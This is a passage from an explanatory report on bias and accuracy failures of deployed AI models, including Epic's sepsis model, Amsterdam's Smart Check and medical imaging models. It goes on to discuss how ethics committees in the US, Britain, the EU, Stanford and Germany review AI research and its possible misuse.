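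At the threshold Michigan examined, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and correctly raised no alarm for 83% of the other patients. Because 6.6% of admissions involved sepsis, the same arithmetic as in the worked example gives about 22 correct alarms and 159 false ones per 1,000 admissions. These numbers match the study's finding that 12% of alarms were correct and the MedCity News (2021) report that alerts went off for nearly a fifth of patients. MedCity also misreads the AUROC as meaning that the model classified 63% of patients correctly.

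The disagreement with Epic was partly about how to define sepsis. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Hospitals bill for sepsis after someone has recognised it, but ward staff need a warning before then.

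Other hospitals had similar trouble. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies covering 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. But a model doesn't always perform worse in a new hospital. Epic's patient deterioration index had an AUROC of 0.79 in outside tests, almost exactly the company's own figure.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems, each of which had first tuned it on its own past patients. The new version outperformed the old one in every system, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, but 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

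The same study shows why a hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set its alarm at a score of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set its alarm at 37. If the two had swapped thresholds, Michigan would have missed more patients and Emory would have had more false alarms.

The sepsis model could also influence the data used to judge it. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the measured accuracy. They found no significant rise in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small.

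Their fairness audit found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. The problem with Epic's first version is therefore best described as inaccuracy. A missed diagnosis can harm patients in any group, and so can nurses who have learned to ignore the alarm.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam used Smart Check for its original purpose, so the case does not involve repurposing. It shows how much results in live use can differ from those of a careful test even when the purpose stays the same. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw published their investigation of the system in 2025.

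The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find problems in a larger share of those investigations, and avoid bias. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect and gave it 15 pieces of information, none of them nationality or gender. The model learned from past investigations, so it could pick up the habits of the caseworkers behind them. More than half of the applications in the training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the existing process flagged only about 7% of people. A test with 90% sensitivity and specificity would be correct for 90% of the applications it flagged if half of all applications were worth investigating, but for only about 40% if 7% were.

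The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The developers then changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, and the gap nearly disappeared. However, the change made the model less fair to full-time parents, whom it was already more likely to flag wrongly.

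From June to August 2023, the new version screened every incoming application. The bias had reversed, so Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. Investigations increased, but the chance that an investigation found something barely changed. The city shelved the pilot that November.

The extra investigations probably occurred because the threshold of 0.56 was too low for a population with far fewer problem cases than the training set. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have prevented them. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The applicants may have changed, the correction may have fitted the old cases too closely, or some of the difference may have been due to chance, since the pilot lasted only three months. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. The episode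 is good evidence that removing bias in a test doesn't guarantee its absence later, but it gives little evidence of what caused the bias in the pilot.

### Chest X-rays and genetic variants

Recent studies have tested foundation models on groups that medical data often neglect.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested the chest X-ray model CheXzero on datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. On 666 images also read by three radiologists, the model was at least as accurate as they were for the three conditions compared. But its performance varied more across demographic groups than theirs did. Across the datasets, it wrongly classified women, Black patients and adults under 40 as healthy more often than other patients, and this error was even more common for Black women. Under-representation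 can't be the whole explanation, because nearly half of the images in the largest dataset came from women.

Such models may infer a patient's age, sex or race and use it as a shortcut. A patient's race could be identified from CheXzero's internal data far better than radiologists could judge it from the image. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (November 2026), Askari and Golnari tested the idea on other X-ray models by erasing most of the readily detectable information about age, sex and race. The gaps in missed illness between age groups narrowed, which supports the idea for age. However, the method was experimental, and a hospital could not install it as a remedy.

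General-purpose models have also shown differences in accuracy between demographic groups. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 diagnostic cases, each in eight versions that differed only in the patient's race and sex. Black patients accounted for four of the ten statistically significant drops in accuracy. An even spread across the four racial groups would have given them two or three, so this is slight evidence of bias against them in particular. No significant differences remained when the researchers prompted the models to reason step by step. All three models have since been superseded.

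Genetic data over-represent people of European ancestry, who make up over 78% of participants in studies that link genes to disease across the whole genome but about 16% of the world's population, according to *Perspective on Bias in Biomedical AI* (Rosen-Zvi, Kan-Tor and colleagues, 2026). This imbalance affects tools that predict whether a variant, a small change in a gene, causes disease. *From conservation scores to language models* (2026), a review, cites a comparison across 14 ancestry groups in which tools trained on clinical databases classified too many variants as harmful in non-European people. Tools that did not depend on human population data performed well. A clinic serving mostly African patients might therefore do better with a tool that was not trained on clinical records.

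Evidence on individual groups is often weaker than it first appears. *Evaluating variant pathogenicity prediction tools to establish African inclusive guidelines* (2025) found that on one dataset such tools caught 66% of harmful variants in African data and 71% in European data, but on another the order reversed, at 77% and 74%. *Reducing demographic bias in biomedical machine learning for cancer detection* (2026) reports that a blood test for cancer had an AUROC of 0.75 for African American patients and 0.85 for others. But only three of the 68 African American patients had cancer, and the uncertainty range for their AUROC ran from 0.27, much worse than chance, to a perfect 1.00. A group missing from the training data is usually missing from the test data too, so bias is hardest to prove for the people most at risk of it.

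### What each remedy can detect

| Remedy | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation of intended use | A mismatch between the tested use and the planned one | Anything the makers did not measure |
| Local validation | Errors in the new population; a badly placed threshold | A bad target, if the test uses the same one |
| Impact assessment before deployment | Who could be harmed, and objections to the use itself | How often the model will actually be wrong |
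| Monitoring afterwards | Changes over time, including a reversed bias | Mistakes about people whom the model never flags |

Documentation takes the least effort, but it only helps people who get it in time and read it. By the time PredPol warned that its software might not be very effective where there was little crime, police officers in Elgin, Illinois, were already using it and had complained about it. Documentation is also often missing. Rosen-Zvi and colleagues found that only 2.7% of 4,514 abstracts in genomics and related fields mentioned participants' ancestry or ethnicity, though some of the full papers may have done so.

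A document can also be out of date as soon as the model goes live. In the Dutch Algorithm Register, Amsterdam told residents that it had analysed Smart Check for bias, and it listed equal treatment among the pilot's advantages. None of the four cases shows that documentation changed what a buyer or agency did.

Local validation has a better record. Outside tests exposed the weaknesses of Epic's first sepsis model, and Wong and colleagues write that the second version addressed the earlier concerns about method. The second version was also trained using a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). This is good evidence that validation can improve a product, but the improvement has spread slowly, and more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original in August 2025. The 2026 validation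 also wasn't designed to test whether the new version saves lives.

Validation works only if it measures the outcome that matters. A hospital that checked the health-cost software against its own bills would have approved it. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate. They were able to do this because they had compared scores with illness.

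An impact assessment can help people decide whether the model should be used in this way at all, even if it is accurate. The EU's AI Act will require public bodies, and some private ones such as life and health insurers, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most of the high-risk systems on its list. They must describe who is likely to be affected, how those people could be harmed, how staff will oversee the system and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must also update the assessment if these facts change, which could reveal function creep. This duty, like the legal responsibilities that pass to a new provider, has been postponed to December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of whether it works.

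According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Amsterdam consulted academics, outside advisers and a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project. The city went ahead with the pilot anyway. An assessment that cannot delay or stop a project may still improve it, but the people at risk have little reason to trust the assessment. Assessments also come early, but many harms from AI research become evident only at later stages, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) notes.

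Monitoring had the clearest effect on an outcome in these cases, because it led Amsterdam to stop. The city had set its aims in advance and recorded results by group, so it could see the failure within months. Many agencies never check for such failures. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

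Even Amsterdam could no longer compare Smart Check with its caseworkers during the pilot, because the model had completely replaced the old screening. An agency could avoid this by sending a small random sample of cases through the old process, regardless of the model's score. The sample would also reveal mistakes about people the model had cleared, and give the next version some data that the model had not selected.

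## What ethics committees may and can review

A research ethics committee reviews a study before it begins, when changes are easiest to make. The committee that approved Sorrel's study could have asked why most of the volunteers were students and staff, but not about mobile clinics, because nobody had thought of them yet.

An ethics committee's ability to catch problems depends on its remit (what it may consider), its jurisdiction (whose work it sees) and its capacity (what its members can judge). A committee of virologists told to ignore later misuse could spot a dangerous model, but its remit would not let it consider the danger. A committee that could consider misuse, but reviewed only studies with human participants, would never see a model trained on public sequences. Training in machine learning would not help either committee, because neither problem is a lack of capacity.

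### From application to approval

In the United States, most federally funded research on people comes under the Common Rule, a set of regulations that many agencies share. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) sets out how review works. An institutional review board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. The researcher submits a plan and the consent forms. For some low-risk studies, the chair or an experienced member can approve the plan alone but can't reject it. Other studies need approval from a majority of the members present at a meeting.

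The board checks that the risks to participants are as low as is practical and are reasonable given what the study may achieve. It also checks that participants are selected fairly, that they will give informed consent where the rules require it, and that their data will stay private. If it rejects a study, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond, but the rule provides no appeal to anyone else. University officials can block a study that the board approved, but they can't approve one that it rejected.

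The focus on participants is a response to the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors observed Black men with syphilis for decades and left them untreated. Newspapers exposed the study in 1972. Two years later Congress passed the National Research Act, which created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research (1979) to identify the principles that should govern such research. The men had never properly agreed to what was done to them, so consent and limits on each participant's risk became the core of the system.

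The Tuskegee syphilis study also harmed people who were not its subjects. SACHRP, the committee that advised the US health department on protecting research participants, reports in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) that the government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis from men in the study.

### The exclusion of long-range effects

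When a board weighs a study's risks, it may count the importance of the expected knowledge in the study's favour. But under section 46.111(a)(2) of the Code of Federal Regulations, it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, as risks within its responsibility.

In *Third-Party Risks in Research* (2007), the philosopher Daniel Hausman separates the risks of carrying out a study, such as a vaccine volunteer infecting a relative, from the risks of what it finds. He gives two reasons for leaving the risks of findings out of ethics review. Weighing a participant's safety against the value of knowledge is already a vague task, and leaving out the effects of findings makes it more manageable. Boards also have no way to coordinate with one another, so they are badly placed to make science policy. SACHRP adds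 that long-range effects are speculative and often depend on a chain of later events.

These are good reasons for not asking a hospital board to predict how virology will develop, but they don't justify counting only the good effects. SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) points out that boards may consider benefits to people outside a study but not the corresponding harms. Under the Common Rule, Sorrel's board could have counted better vaccines as a benefit of the study, but could not have counted vaccine-evading viruses as a risk.

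The exclusion still lets boards consider some harm to people who are not research subjects. In its paper on non-subjects, SACHRP recommended that boards do so when the harm is more than minimal, foreseeable and a direct result of the research. For example, a board reviewing a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenage offenders should consider whether the study might stigmatise their families, but not whether it might lead a government to send such boys to boot camps.

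That line is hard to apply consistently. The same paper lists discrimination by life insurers among the harms to relatives in a study of dementia genes, and advises boards to identify and reduce such harms. But it later treats the denial of life insurance to families in a study of suicide as too remote to consider. The two cases may differ, but sensible boards could easily disagree about how.

Any harm from the release of Sorrel's weights would probably count as remote. The researchers posted the weights themselves, but harm depended on what a stranger or a company then chose to do. Under SACHRP's approach, even severe harm is remote if the causal chain is long, so a possible pandemic could be outside the board's remit.

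Boards can't expect SACHRP to clarify any of this, because the committee ceased to exist on 31 March 2025, according to HHS's *SACHRP Committee*. HHS's *2022 SACHRP Recommendations* (2022) states that the committee's papers were always advisory and did not represent official policy.

### Britain and the European Commission

The exclusion is part of American regulation. British committees also concentrate on participants, but it is less settled how far they should consider wider effects. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate at the University of Oxford about whether committees should assess the environmental, social, cultural and political effects of research. Nobody there could point to guidance on how to make such judgements, or on whether to make them at ethics review or at the funding stage. An Oxford committee may therefore be freer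 than an American one to ask about a model's later uses, but lack an agreed way to act on the answer.

The European Commission asks about misuse in its ethics appraisal of the research projects it funds. Applicants complete a self-assessment, which covers whether someone could misuse the project's materials, methods, technologies or results. Independent experts examine proposals that raise serious issues. They can set conditions that become part of the grant agreement, and the Commission can check on the project while it runs.

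This gives the Commission's reviewers a much wider remit than an American board has. Because the appraisal is tied to funding, it also covers projects with no human participants. If Sorrel's makers had applied for EU money, they would have had to consider misuse before collecting any data. But applicants, who want the grant, make the first assessment, and the Commission has less control once the project ends. The appraisal is also less developed for AI. *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics* (Aucouturier and Grinbaum, 2025) notes that its AI chapter lists ethical concerns without explaining how reviewers should judge an applicant's answers.

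### Whose work a board sees

An American ethics board has jurisdiction only over research on "human subjects". These are living people whom a researcher deals with directly, or whose identifiable private information or samples the researcher uses. Much AI research involves neither. Elisa Hurley, the executive director of PRIM&R, an association for research-ethics professionals, gives three reasons why so much of it escapes review in the association's *AI and the “downstream” risks of research* (2022): companies own and use much of the data, other data are public or have had names removed, and the most serious harms fall on people who encounter the finished model.

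The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. It usually does not cover a company that trains a model on its own customers' data with its own money, though other rules may apply, such as those for medical-device trials. The company that trained Sorrel further on clinic records might never have needed to seek review from an ethics board.

Some government work also falls outside the rule. Public health surveillance doesn't count as research, and federally run or supported studies of public benefit programmes are exempt, including studies of how people obtain benefits. A federal project to test an algorithm for screening benefit claims could therefore go ahead without a board's approval, although the agency would have to put it on a public list first.

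Public and anonymised data account for most of the rest. SACHRP thought the exemption for reusing existing data could cover much AI research, even though it was not designed for that purpose. The exemption lets researchers use private information without review if it is publicly available, or if they record it so that nobody can readily identify the people and promise not to re-identify them. SACHRP doubted that removing names still protects people, because combining datasets can often reveal who they are. The regulations require federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years, and in October 2022 SACHRP called that re-examination overdue.

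A board's jurisdiction also shrinks after approval. It must normally review a continuing study at least once a year, and researchers must report any change to the plan. But yearly review usually stops once only data analysis remains. Training a model on data already collected is a form of analysis, so yearly review may stop just as the model is being built. The board can choose to continue these reviews, but it must record why.

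### A diagnostic model trained on old records

Suppose a hospital team trains a model to find early lung cancer on 50,000 scans from the hospital's archive, then tries it on current patients and licenses it to a company. Under the US rules, the ethics board's involvement would vary by stage.

| Stage | What the board would probably do |
|---|---|
| Training on scans recorded without identifying details | Nothing, beyond perhaps confirming that the work is exempt |
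| Training on identifiable scans | Often nothing, if health-privacy law already governs the use; otherwise a quick review |
| Trial in which the model could affect patients' care | Review the risks to those patients and the arrangements for consent |
| Sale to other hospitals | Nothing |

The quick review would mostly concern privacy and the fair selection of subjects. The team probably wouldn't need consent from the 50,000 patients. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a board may waive consent if the research poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver won't harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and the research isn't practicable without the waiver. Tracing thousands of former patients would often be impracticable.

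The choice of scans can determine whether the model will miss more cancers in one group than in another, so the first two stages are a good time to look for bias, but they are also when the board does least. SACHRP expected most boards to read the exclusion of long-range effects as barring them from considering group harms, such as profiling or the reinforcement of existing bias. The rule on fair selection might still let a member ask who is missing from the archive. But the rule exists to share the burdens and benefits of taking part in research, so the team could reasonably reply that a patient whose scan it never used has borne no burden.

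Some developers argue that training or validating an algorithm isn't research, because it doesn't aim at generalisable knowledge. SACHRP accepted this argument only where the developers will apply the algorithm only to the original dataset. Otherwise, it wanted the same degree of oversight as for a new diagnostic test. That degree of oversight seems right for the lung-cancer model, which is useful only if it works on new scans.

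Europe has a similar gap at the training stage. The review *Ethical and Regulatory Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Research* reports that European ethics committees give binding opinions on clinical studies, but no clear, uniform framework covers preliminary research that trains AI on human data. As a result, researchers' plans often omit a model's properties and the data used to train and test it, and committees judge the plans by different criteria. Britain's rules for health-service research also generally exclude studies that only reuse patient information collected during normal care, provided the researchers can't identify the patients.

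### A protein model with no participants

Suppose a laboratory trains a model only on public viral sequences, to predict which mutations help a virus evade antibodies. An American ethics board has no jurisdiction, even if the model could be misused, because a virus isn't a human subject. If the laboratory adds blood samples from volunteers, as Sorrel's makers did, the board must review the blood collection, but it still can't consider how others might misuse the model.

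Hausman similarly argues that research findings can be dangerous whether or not people took part in the study, so a body that reviews only human research is the wrong one to control them. He describes a board at the University of Wisconsin that had to consider transplanting a monkey's liver into a dying patient, which might have introduced a new infection into the human population. The board limited itself to the patient's interests only after hearing that others had been alerted to the wider danger.

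An institution's biosafety committee has no jurisdiction over the weights of a biological model, because its remit covers only physical material, such as recombinant or synthetic genes. In some ways, though, these committees are better suited to the problem than ethics boards. SACHRP describes them as assessing worker safety, public health, and agricultural and environmental protection, so their concerns extend well beyond the people in a study.

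The committee would normally get involved only if someone proposed to make one of the predicted variants in a laboratory. A university could ask it to examine software anyway, but members who understand ventilation and pathogens may not know how easily someone could train a published model further.

SACHRP advised ethics boards to rely on specialist committees where these have the expertise and authority to manage a risk. This works for radiation, which many institutions leave to a radiation safety committee, but not for the protein model, because the specialist committee has no authority over it either. Of the bodies considered here, only the European Commission, through its ethics appraisal, would have both the remit and the jurisdiction to ask about possible misuse of the model at the start, and only if the laboratory had applied for EU funding.

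### What committees can judge

Evidence on ethics committees' capacity to review AI comes mostly from workshops, interviews and training sessions. It gives a fair idea of what committees find difficult but doesn't show how many could review AI projects competently.

For its 2022 study, the Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed the literature and held workshops and interviews with committee members and researchers. It concluded that the role, scope and function of most academic and corporate committees were insufficient for the ethical challenges of AI and data science. The study is four years old, but it identified problems with committees' remit and jurisdiction as well as their skill, and remit and jurisdiction have changed little in the United States. Kerasidou and colleagues report that the study also found many committees and researchers falling back on data-protection law, understandably,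 since it gives committees definite questions to ask. But a model can comply with every privacy rule and still be dangerous or biased.

Oxford provides a rare inside account of a university trying to improve its ethics review. Its central ethics committee, which sets policy and leaves individual applications to subcommittees, began reconsidering its approach to AI in 2023. In March 2024 it helped organise a half-day workshop for researchers and committee members. Participants thought the existing principles and structures were a good basis for reviewing AI research. They worried that the process might be too slow, and that a team might switch to a newer AI technique between approval and the start of the study. They also feared that committees would treat every project involving AI as high-risk, even one that used a model only to turn findings into art.

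The workshop produced seven recommendations. The university is setting up a panel of specialists to advise its committees and a register of AI studies. It is also considering training for committee members and monitoring applications to see whether a "rolling review", which would revisit a project as it changes, could work. Broader effects on society proved harder to act on, and the workshop's organisers suggested that funders, data banks and the bodies that approve new technologies might be better placed to assess them.

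All of the article's authors took part in the workshop, and the article reports no results from the new measures. It is therefore better evidence of what one wealthy university thought it lacked than of what works. Smaller institutions may struggle to assemble a panel of AI specialists. Some institutions have formed a group that works with PRIM&R because boards lacked guidance on AI and big data, and the group is writing checklists and worksheets that others can adapt.

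American boards also have less central support than before. The advocacy group Public Citizen reports that the federal office overseeing them shrank to about ten staff in the spring of 2025, compared with about 40 at full strength. Meanwhile, the need for guidance has grown, and in September 2026 the WHO (2026) published recommendations for committees, researchers, regulators and funders on the ethics review of AI-related health research.

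Training can probably improve committee members' judgement, though the evidence is thin. Aucouturier and Grinbaum cite a 2017 review of 106 ethics courses, none of which offered targeted training on AI in health care. They have since run three-hour sessions for committee members in France and South Africa. Members hear an introduction to AI, use a checklist to review invented projects in groups, and compare their conclusions. The checklist covers topics including bias, data, human oversight, biosecurity and whether someone could misuse the system.

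In one invented project, which resembles Sorrel, a team would train a model to predict viral mutations, generate hypothetical variants to help design drugs, and put the data and the model in an open repository. Biosecurity ranked as the most serious concern. This suggests that people without a background in weapons control can recognise such a danger when prompted to look for it. It doesn't show that they would notice it unprompted, or that they could distinguish a model that adds real risk from one that only sounds alarming.

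The trainers also found that many members still rated hallucinations (plausible but false outputs) as the most serious problem with newer models, although the trainers considered them less pressing than a few years earlier. They warned members that a completed checklist can give a false impression of ethical clearance. Feedback from the sessions was favourable, but it was qualitative and came from people who had just taken the course. A better test would be to give trained and untrained committees the same projects some months later, including one dangerous project that no checklist question covers.

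## Whether ethics bodies should oversee access and later use

One way to close these gaps would be to make ethics committees responsible for overseeing access and later use. In *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, Brenneis (2025) argues that safeguards have to begin early in the research process because AI is so difficult to govern. Brenneis gives research ethics committees a crucial role in judging whether others could misuse a model, by analogy with the committees that review medical research, and wants review tailored to AI. Checklists and pre-registration (recording a study's plan before it starts) would support the committees' work.

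The proposal depends on four claims: researchers can foresee some harms while they are still working, nobody else examines those harms in time, an ethics body can judge them, and its judgement changes what people do. Opponents dispute all four. Universities, funders and conferences have already tried several kinds of wider review, so some evidence is available.

### Whether researchers can foresee misuse

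In 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) asked for advice on adding ethical, social, safety and security factors to how it judges grant proposals. COGR, an association of American research institutions, was sceptical. Its *Response to NSF RFI on CHIPS and Science Act, Section 10343* (2024) called it an "impossible task" to predict what an unknown wrongdoer might do with the results of basic research.

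An ethics committee can foresee the kinds of misuse a model allows even if it can't predict who will misuse it. In one proposal at Stanford University, researchers wanted to build a model that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic. According to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, they read the examples on an ethics form and realised, without needing to know who might do it, that someone could use the model to find toxic chemicals.

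Foresight of this kind is easier for a tool with a definite function than for a general method, where COGR's objection is much stronger. Such foresight can also produce too many warnings. Stanford's reviewers have found a risk of deliberate misuse in 61% of the institute's projects, too large a share for anyone to use the warning to decide which models to restrict.

### Whether another body already does the work

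COGR urged the NSF to build on existing reviews rather than add a layer that could duplicate them. This is a reasonable complaint for laboratory work on dangerous pathogens, but there is much less to duplicate when a university trains a model entirely on a computer, since biosafety committees don't review software and journals often act too late. In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, the bioethicist Bryn Williams-Jones observes that no single actor oversees how people use a technology once it moves to a new setting.

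Delay is a more serious objection. Another group may publish first while a committee deliberates, and a vaccine team may have only weeks. COGR suggests a sensible compromise in which the NSF would require detailed risk assessments in higher-risk programmes and, elsewhere, a short default statement that the applicant has considered the risks and found no significant ones. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes a similar system already used by the European Union, which reserves full ethics assessments for proposals with serious or complex issues.

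### Expertise and academic freedom

The Ada Lovelace Institute found that many ethics committees lack the expertise to deal with AI. Universities can partly fix this by bringing in specialists, as some German committees do for security questions. But COGR points out that neither researchers nor reviewers have the information needed to identify threats to national security, so an ethics committee should not be expected to discover that an apparently respectable partner works for a weapons programme.

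Committees might also use a wider remit to block research they dislike. A reader of a blog post by PRIM&R, the research-ethics association, recalled a discussion showing that some review-board staff would regard research supporting the value of gun control as harmful. Other boards would presumably say the same of research that undermined it. If "harm to society" is enough to stop a study, approval could depend on who sits on the committee.

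In her post, Elisa Hurley argues that scientists receive public money and goodwill in the expectation that their work will serve the public. Academic freedom on those terms is compatible with asking scientists to think about later uses of their work and take some responsibility for them. This is a good argument for making researchers answer questions, but a weak one for letting a committee veto topics. A committee would threaten academic freedom much less if it had to name a specific harm and a plausible way it could happen, and if its conditions applied to the release of a model rather than to the research question.

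### Box-ticking and companies

Even a competent review achieves little if applicants treat it as paperwork. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that for some researchers ethics approval has become a "tick box" exercise to complete before the real work. They propose keeping the review beforehand and adding another afterwards. A committee could then at least compare what a team promised with what it did, although for a model with public weights the comparison might come too late to prevent harm.

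A university committee also has no authority over companies. Some companies have their own committees, but the Ada Lovelace Institute reports that critics find corporate laboratories opaque about how they make decisions. COGR fears that heavier rules would push talented scientists towards the private sector, where fewer of the rules apply. There is no good answer to this concern for models that companies build themselves, such as GPT-Rosalind, because ethics review can't do much about them. For a model that starts in a university, a committee that acts before release can influence the terms on which a company first gets it.

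### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to cover risks to society that an institutional review board leaves out. To get busy researchers to take part, its founders tied the review to grant funding. Applicants for a grant from Stanford HAI must submit a statement of their project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and of how they will address them. After HAI picks the proposals it would like to fund, at least two members of an interdisciplinary faculty panel read each one. HAI doesn't release the grant until the process is complete.

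*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the panel's first year, when it reviewed six large grants and 35 small ones. The panel asked all six large projects and ten of the small ones to respond to its concerns, and three of the small ones went through more than one round. It eventually supported all 41, though HAI had kept the final decision.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their research, and all were willing to go through it again. But Bernstein and colleagues did not measure the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few applicants had chosen this grant because of the review. The survey shows that researchers found the review useful, but it can't show whether the review prevented harm, because nobody compared the projects with similar ones that had no review.

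In one case, a team developing AI tutors planned to reward the software for keeping students engaged over the long term. The panel noticed that the software might learn to concentrate on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglect those at risk of dropping out. The team agreed to work with experts on educational equity, test the system with diverse groups, and design the tutors on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room.

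Another team wanted to detect stress at work noninvasively, and recognised that oppressive employers might use the technology for surveillance. Its first statement promised only to take privacy seriously. After two rounds of discussion, the team agreed that every paper would explain the privacy-preserving parts of its design and why they mattered. This might influence other engineers, but it wouldn't bind an employer who bought a version without those parts.

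In both cases the panel changed what the researchers would do. It had far less influence over what others would do later, and sometimes nobody knew what to suggest. The team with the toxicity model offered to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it. The panel wanted more, so the team consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel for help. Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025) quotes David Magnus, one of the review's founders, as saying that researchers had been asking how to prevent misuse but "had no idea of what to do". Magnus and others have since published a framework that recommends measures such as restricted access, and ways to stop a project whose risks outweigh its benefits.

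Unlike many ethics initiatives, the review has lasted. By November 2024 it had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, and The Stanford Daily reports that it has begun to expand beyond HAI's grants. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals due in August 2026, still required a one-page statement and listed the review's recommendations among the selection criteria. HAI expected to award about 25 one-year grants of up to $75,000 each. The original plan was to re-examine projects through their annual reports to the funder, but a one-year grant gives the panel little chance to see what happens to a model later.

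### Germany's local commissions

Germany has built a much larger system with weaker powers. In 2014 the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, created a joint committee on security-relevant research. Research is security-relevant if it could produce knowledge, products or technologies that someone could misuse to harm people, their rights or the environment. It becomes research "of concern" if the misuse could follow directly and the damage could be significant. The joint committee leaves individual cases to commissions at universities and research institutes. At least 122 of these commissions advise more than 300 institutions, according to Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert (2024), in *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*.

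Four surveys found at least 124 cases between 2016 and 2023, or about one per commission in eight years. Nine ended in wholly negative advice. The true number is certainly higher, since only about half of the institutions' contact persons answered the latest survey. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert conclude that research of concern is a rare exception. Another explanation for the low number is that researchers don't know whom to ask. The contact persons rated their own commission's visibility below 50% on average. A commission with hardly any cases also has little chance to build experience.

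For 2022 and 2023, the survey recorded at least 30 projects from 11 commissions. Seven were in biology, six in engineering and two in computer science, while the replies gave no field for the other 15. It isn't known whether any involved AI. The joint committee's AI examples, such as a model that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs, come from published research, not from the commissions' files. The German figures therefore show that local commissions can handle dual-use questions, but provide almost no evidence of how well they would judge a protein model.

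But the conditions these commissions set would suit such a model. They approved 11 of the 30 projects with conditions. One condition required researchers working with potential pandemic pathogens to bring risky results back to the commission before publishing them. In other cases, the commission advised the team to restrict what it published. Commissions advised against two projects, one that looked like arms development and one that involved Chinese partners known to work with the military.

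A commission's decision does not bind the researcher. This is explicit in the model statute in the 2026 guide *Leitfaden für die Arbeit der Kommissionen für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung*, from the Joint Committee of DFG and Leopoldina. Under the statute, a commission has at least five members, normally including a lawyer and someone from ethics, philosophy or theology. It can open a case without waiting for an application, and researchers must answer truthfully and hand over relevant documents. It gives written reasons for any conditions or negative advice and sends its decision to the institution's leadership, who could presumably act on it. The full review should take no more than four weeks, whereas cases in the 2022–23 survey took between one week and three months.

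The guide also lets a commission review a project again later and withdraw its approval if a serious or unexpected risk appears. It asks whether comparable information is already public and what harm might come from not doing the research, two questions that would improve almost any review of a scientific model. Its definition of research "of concern" is less helpful, because it counts misuse as direct only if no substantial further steps are needed. A commission that read this strictly could dismiss the danger of a virus model because someone would still have to make the virus.

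### Data access committees and conference statements

Data access committees come closest to doing what this proposal requires. They decide who may use genomic or health data after the original study has gathered it. The committee checks whether an applicant's project fits what the participants agreed to and whether the data will be secure. Approval normally covers named people and a stated purpose, so someone with a new purpose has to apply again.

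These committees have power because a custodian holds the data and can refuse to release them. They are therefore a useful precedent for models whose weights stay on a server, but not for models that anyone can download. Their decisions can also be slow and seem arbitrary, as with the NIH's committees, and a committee that checks consent and privacy may never ask about biological misuse. Reviewing for misuse would require new members as well as a new question on the form.

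AI conferences tried much lighter requirements. NeurIPS, one of the largest, required authors to include a statement of broader impacts in 2020, then replaced it with a checklist in 2021. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed a sample of the statements and found that they varied in how specific they were about consequences. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collected the statements from all the 2020 papers and concluded that authors needed better incentives and clearer guidance.

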